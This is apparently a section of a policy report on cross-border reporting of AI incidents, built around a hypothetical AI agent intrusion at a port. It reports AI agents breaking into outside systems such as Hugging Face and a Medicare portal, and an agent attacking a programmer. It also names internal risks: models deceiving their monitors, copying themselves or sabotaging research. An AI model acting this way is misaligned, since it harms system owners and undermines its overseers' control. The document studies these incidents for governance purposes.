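Even with full access, investigators have more material than they can read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face case. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

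For Country B, the greater difficulty is that these evaluators are meant to inform the public, not foreign governments. None of the published terms requires them to warn a victim, and confidentiality agreements bind them. METR's team at Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company can end the arrangement, and the home state could classify what the evaluators have seen. The evaluators could attribute an incident to their host with near certainty, but they would find nothing if the agent belonged to another developer. No comparable arrangement at a Chinese developer appears to be public.

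### Who found the incidents of 2026

| Incident | Who found it | Who linked it to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face and OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Three intrusions during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| False visa applications | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it |
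| RubyGems | Outside researchers | Outside researchers; OpenAI acknowledged only harmless use |
| US Department of Education | Outside researchers | Outside researchers, from tags and tactics |
| Library and Archives Canada | Outside researchers | Nobody with confidence |

According to OpenAI's account in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, the security teams at OpenAI and Hugging Face each noticed the activity on their own systems before the companies contacted each other. This is the only case in the table where the victim is known to have caught a serious intrusion as it happened, and Hugging Face is an AI company with unusually good tools. The public accounts credit no government, cloud company or whistleblower with finding any of these incidents. The embedded evaluators arrived too late for the table to be a fair test of them.

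The list is also biased towards what outsiders can see. Researchers found agents on public websites because that is where they could look.

### Incidents that leave no outside trace

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The accident released so little radiation that foreign instruments had almost nothing to measure. Other governments learned the details largely because the US State Department sent them the American regulator's reports.

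Many AI incidents leave no trace outside the developer. A model might deceive the people who monitor it, try to copy itself to another machine inside the company, or sabotage the research it is helping with. None of this sends traffic to a foreign server, so outsiders have no log to read and no public page to find. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, cites 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face intrusion, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outsiders have documented far fewer incidents.

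Internal incidents matter to other countries because the same fault can affect them once the developer releases the model or a successor. Better containment will make internal incidents a larger share of all incidents. Now that OpenAI has cut its research environments off from the live internet, an agent that misbehaves there is less likely to hurt anyone abroad, and outsiders are less likely to hear of it. Only the developer, its employees and its evaluators can reveal such an incident, and all of them are usually within the home state's jurisdiction.

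### Why detection helps a state to get the rest

After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them said publicly that OpenAI refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the German wiki episode almost immediately after the researchers published their evidence. A question about 3,103 agents on a named website is harder to turn away than a general one, because a false answer would be easy to expose.

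A government is also more likely to report an incident if others might detect it. In the earlier hypothetical example of voluntary channels, the government that stayed silent would report the incident if foreign monitoring raised the chance of exposure from one in four to one in two.

A state that detects incidents can also test whether a disclosure is complete. Suppose Country B has found ten intrusions and asks the developer for a full list without revealing which ones it knows about. If only six of the ten appear, the list probably covers about 60% of the incidents that Country B can detect. Ten cases give only a rough estimate, and the test doesn't cover internal incidents, but it would catch a developer that discloses only what the press has already reported.

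Evidence gathered from outside cannot force the home state to explain an incident. Russia still denies the ruthenium release despite more than 1,300 measurements. But those measurements let European governments tell their citizens within weeks that the levels were harmless. The port authority's logs could likewise be enough to find the leftover program and get the ships moving, even if Country A never explains where the program came from.

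## A reporting scheme that works without the home state's help

A combined scheme could begin with the port's own logs and add questions sent directly to the developer and warnings to other harbours, all without Country A's permission. Most of its parts already exist in some field, but nobody has put them together for AI. The designers would first have to decide which incidents are urgent enough to alert officials in several countries at any hour.

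### Which incidents should cross a border

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) selects eight tests from 27 candidates collected from AI laws, incident databases and other industries. An assessor works through the eight in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" mobilises an international response, "alert" informs other countries or offers them help, and "discard" leaves the matter to national authorities or the developer.

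| Criterion | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help to cause the incident? | Discard if clearly not; if unclear, keep the case open and investigate |
| 2. Scope | Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as defence? | The framework excludes no field |
| 3. Immediate danger | Did a model give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction? Did the weights of a dangerous model leak? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop the system? | Escalate on any yes, even if nobody has come to harm |
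| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess the group's combined harm |
| 5. Severity | Has any one type of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has the incident done harm in two countries, or is it crossing a border in a way that only action abroad can stop? | Escalate; some milder cases of spread lead to an alert |
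| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible damage in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Did the world narrowly avoid severe harm from a fault that other systems may share? | Alert |

The team tested the criteria on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation: a hacking campaign in which state-backed attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code, the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a Russian-linked effort to plant propaganda in AI training data. Two led to an alert. In one, researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. In the other, an agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code.

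The remaining three cases, which ended in "discard", were an alleged ricin plot in India in which AI's role was unconfirmed, the Israeli military's targeting systems, and OpenAI's failure to warn the police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada. The testers set the targeting systems aside as military, which is odd because the framework excludes no field. That case would have been the most severe of the ten. A military exclusion would be a bad idea for Country B, since the ships are stuck whoever the agent was working for.

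Laws that require reports only after confirmed harm, as California's SB 53 does for stolen model weights, miss cases in which the developer has seen a danger but no damage. Laws that assess one event at a time miss harm that accumulates. A single deepfake might rate level 2 or 3, while millions of them together rate 4 or 5. Some legal thresholds are also useless for quick decisions during an incident, such as the EU's "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

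The team's own criteria have weaknesses too. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm scored above level 3 in any category, and the paper attributes the decision to escalate mostly to their spread across borders. Ongoing harm is another difficulty. About 500,000 people a week show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT, so the criterion on spread would always be met. Gomez and colleagues suggest responding to an unusual rise instead, as financial regulators do with fraud.

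Ten incidents are a small sample, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The test also dates from April 2026, before the break-ins by agents became public. An assessor looking only at the Medicare breach would probably have chosen "discard", because the harm was slight, reversible and not spreading. Considering it together with the Hugging Face intrusion might have led to escalation, because the two incidents affected organisations in two countries. But the assessor would have had to know about both, and the framework looks back only about 30 days for incidents with the same technical cause, which is less time than OpenAI took to document the breach. The port incident would qualify for escalation on its own if the agent might still be running and only its developer, in Country A, could stop it.

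These criteria are reasonable for deciding when to mobilise many governments, but too strict for deciding when to tell a server's owner about a break-in. The scheme needs a second, much lower threshold, which a developer would meet as soon as it had reason to believe that its agent had entered someone else's system without permission. According to Schwab and colleagues, guidance for South Korean financial companies sets an even lower threshold, under which a concern that an incident may occur is enough to trigger a report to the supervisor.

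### Who reports, and what they send first

Suppose a group of countries sets up a small incident office, staffed around the clock. Any developer that serves a member country's market must report incidents to it. Victims, other governments, outside researchers, evaluators and employees may also report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also describes a system that takes both mandatory and voluntary reports. The office rates its confidence that an AI was involved in each reported incident and keeps doubtful reports open while it checks, as the framework's first criterion recommends.

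The developer sends a short notice within 24 hours of first having reason to suspect its agent, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. The notice lists the affected system, the times, the network addresses, anything the agent left behind, and whether the agent has stopped. The developer sends it to the server's owner and the office at the same time, so that one unattended inbox doesn't hold it up. Within 30 days, the developer also sends a technical report on the causes, which identifies anything still unknown.

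A notice that described the flaw would help attackers find it, so the details should go only to the owner and to the company that makes the software. Other ports with the same software would get protective advice, such as taking the booking module offline until a repair is ready. A skilled attacker could still learn something from that advice, but without it the other ports would remain exposed to a flaw that at least one agent has already found.

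A low threshold could also bring the many minor reports that the Frontier Model Forum fears. Public incidents alone would not overwhelm an office, since *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a count of 370 for 2025, about one a day. Private incidents could, judging by how many organisations OpenAI has had to notify. The office could let developers send trivial repeats as a monthly list, and its staff could read closely only those reports that meet an escalation criterion or resemble another report. Similar reports merit close reading because five minor notices from five ports may be more informative than one dramatic notice. Schwab and colleagues note that financial regulators already make firms group their incidents to find common causes.

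### Questions, logs and secrets

After receiving a credible report, the office sends a verification request with a 24-hour deadline, as the WHO does for outbreaks. The office contacts the home state and the developer separately, so neither has to wait for the other. The questions should be narrow enough to answer in a day, such as whether an agent under the recipient's control contacted a specific address between 2 and 5 am and whether it is still running. A government may reply that it does not know, but it must then list what it did to find out.

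At first the office may not know which developer to ask. There are few frontier developers, so it could send the addresses and times to every one that serves its members' markets and require each to answer yes or no. A false "no" would carry a fine. A dozen companies would then learn that somebody had broken into something at the port, so the office should get the port authority's agreement before it asks.

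In the same message, the office tells the developer and any cloud company to preserve their records for those hours. The order is urgent because developers routinely delete logs, and it is easy to obey because it covers only one night. At this stage, the developer can deposit a cryptographic hash instead of the logs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and an altered file produces a different code. If inspectors see the logs a year later, they can check whether anyone has edited them since the deposit, although they can't tell from the hash whether the logs were complete or accurate to begin with.

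Sensitive material needs separate treatment. The urgent facts may go to any state at risk, and the technical report goes to named engineers in the affected states. Reasoning traces, training records and weights stay with the developer, where inspectors or embedded evaluators can examine them if the developer or its government allows it. The office would also accept secret evidence from third countries and protect the methods used to obtain it, as the nuclear inspectorate learned to do.

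### Warning others without consent

Before it warns other countries, the office gives the developer and the home state six hours to comment. They can correct the warning but not block it. Governments will resist this part of the scheme most, and the strongest objection to it is that the office may be wrong.

The office may also be deceived. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out, in a different context, that someone who wanted to keep restrictions on AI in place could deliberately cause incidents. Imitated traces could also mislead the office. To limit the damage, it can send other ports the addresses and the pattern of behaviour at once, but name a developer only if the developer confirms its role or two independent kinds of evidence point to it, such as a cloud company's account records and a researcher's analysis. If the office makes a mistake, it sends a correction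 to everyone who got the warning.

A warning that names no one can be worth sending even when the evidence is thin. As an invented example, suppose 200 ports each spend $500 checking their servers, for a total of $100,000, and an undetected program would cost a port $1 million. The warning is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of saving at least one port from that loss. This calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms. If an office warned about everything, people would soon ignore its messages.

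### What happens to those who stay silent

A developer can easily ignore a question if there is no penalty for not answering. Of the 27 reporting provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Members of the scheme could agree on joint market conditions under which a developer that does not answer in time first loses permission to run its agents on members' public systems and later faces a fine.

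The other consequence is a form of adverse inference, in which a decision-maker draws an unfavourable conclusion from a refusal to provide evidence. Courts usually apply it to guilt, but here it should apply to risk. If nobody confirms that the agent has stopped, members assume that it is still running and block its addresses. Gomez and colleagues use a similar rule for harm that may be permanent, in which assessors start with the worst case that the first report allows and revise it as evidence arrives.

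Like the WHO's warnings, this rule works even if no one knows why a government is silent. But a member could abuse it to harass a foreign competitor, so each assumption should lapse after 30 days unless the office renews it based on new evidence.

Punishment can make reports less candid, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. Safety regulators have long acted on the same concern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the limited immunity that encourages people in aviation to report voluntarily, and Schwab and colleagues describe Indian guidelines for a national incident database that carries no threat of penalty. The scheme should therefore punish silence, lateness and false answers, but bar members' regulators from basing a fine on an honest report. That protection would not bind prosecutors in Country A, and it should not stop the port authority from using facts about its own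 server to claim damages.

A home state may retaliate, as Trump's tariff threat after the EU's fine on Google suggests. Twenty countries acting on a joint decision are harder to threaten than one small country, but the EU's size did not prevent that threat. Members should start by blocking an address, which is less provocative than a fine and protects the port sooner. Developers are also less likely to leave a large joint market than a small national one, particularly if one report satisfies every member. If a developer does leave, the market conditions no longer bind it, but its agents can still reach every public server in the countries it left.

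| Part of the scheme | What exists for AI | What nobody appears to have tried for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from anyone | The EU's anonymous inbox; volunteer databases | An international office with a duty to follow up outsiders' reports |
| Short notice, then full report | The EU Code's phased reports | A first notice to the victim and an international office at once |
| 24-hour questions | EU requests to individual developers | Deadlines for foreign governments; one question to all developers |
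| Preserving logs | US voluntary practices; EU preservation orders | Hashes of logs held by an international office |
| Protected handling | EU confidentiality rules; an agreement among developers | An office that accepts states' secret evidence |
| Warnings without consent | Reports by independent researchers | An official right to warn other states |
| Consequences for silence | EU fines, not yet imposed for a missing incident report | Joint market conditions; a shared worst-case assumption |

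### Who should run the office

A coalition of willing states could start soonest, because it needs neither American nor Chinese consent. The EU already has legal reporting duties, Australia is preparing its own, and Singapore has said that several governments want prompt reports. Their first step could be an agreement to share copies of the reports each receives.

Members would need working reporting systems, and the six tests in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) would serve as entry conditions. A country should have an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses and formal arrangements for passing information on. It should also have published records of specific incidents it has handled since 2024, and have responded to incidents listed in public databases. The last two are useful because a government can't meet them just by passing a law. Few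 countries would qualify at once, so poorer ones should get warnings without having to meet the conditions. Gomez and colleagues also want countries to describe their response capacity in advance, as all parties to the health regulations do each year, so that others know who will need help.

The coalition's weakness is legitimacy. If it consisted mainly of rich markets, it would invite the complaint that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", which UN Secretary-General António Guterres made in Shanghai in July (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). American officials might also portray it, with some justification, as a club for regulating American companies.

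The network of AI safety institutes has the best technical staff for the work. Its members could examine logs, reproduce a fault and judge whether a repair is adequate. But the United States is a founding member, and an office meant to work without a home state's help should not depend on that state's goodwill. The institutes also need developers to keep giving them early access to models, which makes them poor enforcers. They would be better suited to doing technical analysis for the office than to running it.

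A UN body could include nearly every state and would have the strongest claim to impartiality, but it would be slow. *Should AI Be Organized?*, an essay on Völkerrechtsblog, notes that the nuclear agency's statute took many years to conclude and that members with different interests often deadlock. It proposes starting with a general treaty and adding detailed protocols as states agree. Washington's hostility to "global governance" makes a strong American commitment unlikely soon, and a treaty that both home states were willing to sign might well leave out warnings issued without their consent.

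Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders and notes that the organisation is outside the UN system. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. Many of these countries have no frontier developer but could be affected by an incident, and a coalition built around the EU might neglect them.

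Incident reporting does not seem to be a priority for WAICO so far. RCC, a regional communications body based in Russia, lists WAICO's main functions as common technical standards, compatible systems and support for open-source software. The Völkerrechtsblog essay proposes that such an organisation run incident reporting as well. But China, one of the two main home states, launched WAICO and hosts its headquarters. WAICO would find it hard to question the Chinese government, and American developers would hardly trust it with their logs. It might still be useful for incidents at Chinese developers, if Beijing were more willing to let them report to a body in Shanghai than to one in Brussels.

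The coalition is the best place to start. The institutes would serve as its laboratories, and it would agree with WAICO to exchange urgent warnings. Exchanging addresses and times requires little trust, since each side can check them against its own logs.

### The port incident, hour by hour

Suppose Countries B and C have joined the coalition and Country A has not. The developer sells its products in several member states. The times below are invented and assume that everyone on duty is competent. At hour 0, staff at the port find that the booking system has almost stopped working. By hour 3, their engineers have traced the original intrusion to addresses that belong to the cloud company in Country C, and they report, with low confidence, that it may be the work of an AI agent. At hour 4, the office sends its question to every frontier developer in its members' markets and asks them and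 the cloud company to preserve their records. What happens after that depends on Country A.

| Hour | Country A does not know | Country A knows and stays silent | Country A forbids the developer to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The question reaches the developer's duty engineers, who have noticed nothing | The developer has already told its government, which has told nobody | The government has already ordered the developer to say nothing |
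| 9 | The developer finds the run in its logs and stops the agent | The developer, which stopped the agent overnight, prepares its notice | The developer does not answer |
| 10 | The notice names the leftover program; the office questions Country A and circulates a draft warning for comment | The same notice arrives, and the office takes the same steps | The cloud company confirms that its customer is a firm in Country A; the office questions Country A and circulates a draft warning |
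| 12 | The port deletes the program and the ships start to move | The port deletes the program and the ships start to move | Port engineers are still searching the server |
| 16 | Other ports get a warning that names the developer | Other ports get a warning that names the developer | Other ports get a warning with addresses and behaviour but no name |
| 30 | Country A replies that it has now heard from the developer | No reply | The port finds and deletes the program unaided |
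| 34 | – | The deadline passes and the office records the silence | The deadline passes; members assume the agent is still active and block its addresses |
| Day 30 | Technical report | Technical report | No report; the office decides whether to renew the assumption |

When Country A does not know about an incident, the scheme relies mainly on the foreign office's question to all developers. The question gives the developer a time and an address, and searching for these is far easier than reviewing every run. Country A then learns of the incident from its own developer.

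The port loses almost nothing when Country A stays silent, because the developer answers the questions itself. This depends on the developer caring more about keeping its foreign customers than about avoiding its government's displeasure. An official could privately persuade it to interpret the questions narrowly, and Country B would find that hard to distinguish from a formal ban.

Under a ban, the port loses another 18 hours and the other harbours get a vaguer warning. Even this result depends on Country C allowing the cloud company to identify its customer and resisting any pressure from Country A. If the developer had used its own data centre, the addresses might have pointed to it directly, but no independent company could have confirmed who was using the machines.

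| What Country B wants to know | Country A does not know | Country A stays silent | Country A forbids disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What acted on the server | Hour 10 | Hour 10 | Only what the port's log shows; probably an AI, never confirmed |
| Whether the agent has stopped | Hour 10 | Hour 10 | Never confirmed; the port can check only its own server |
| Which other organisations it reached | Within the month | Within the month, unless the developer limits its search | Only those that find traces themselves |
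| Why it did it | Perhaps by day 30, if the developer can work it out | Perhaps by day 30, if the developer can work it out | Never, unless someone leaks it or the ban ends |
| Whether the repair works | Partly, with outside testing | Partly, with outside testing | Never |
| What Country A knew, and when | Its own account, which is hard to check | Only the date on which the developer told it, if the developer reveals this | Never; the ban itself may stay secret |

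The scheme works as well as it does in this example because the ships stopped and somebody noticed. If the agent had quietly copied the port's files and left, there would have been no hour 0. A developer that knew about the break-in would still owe Country B a notice, and might send one if its government was merely silent. A developer that had not searched its logs would have nothing to report, and the office could not ask about the break-in without a time or address to search for. Under a ban, Country B would probably never learn of the break-in.
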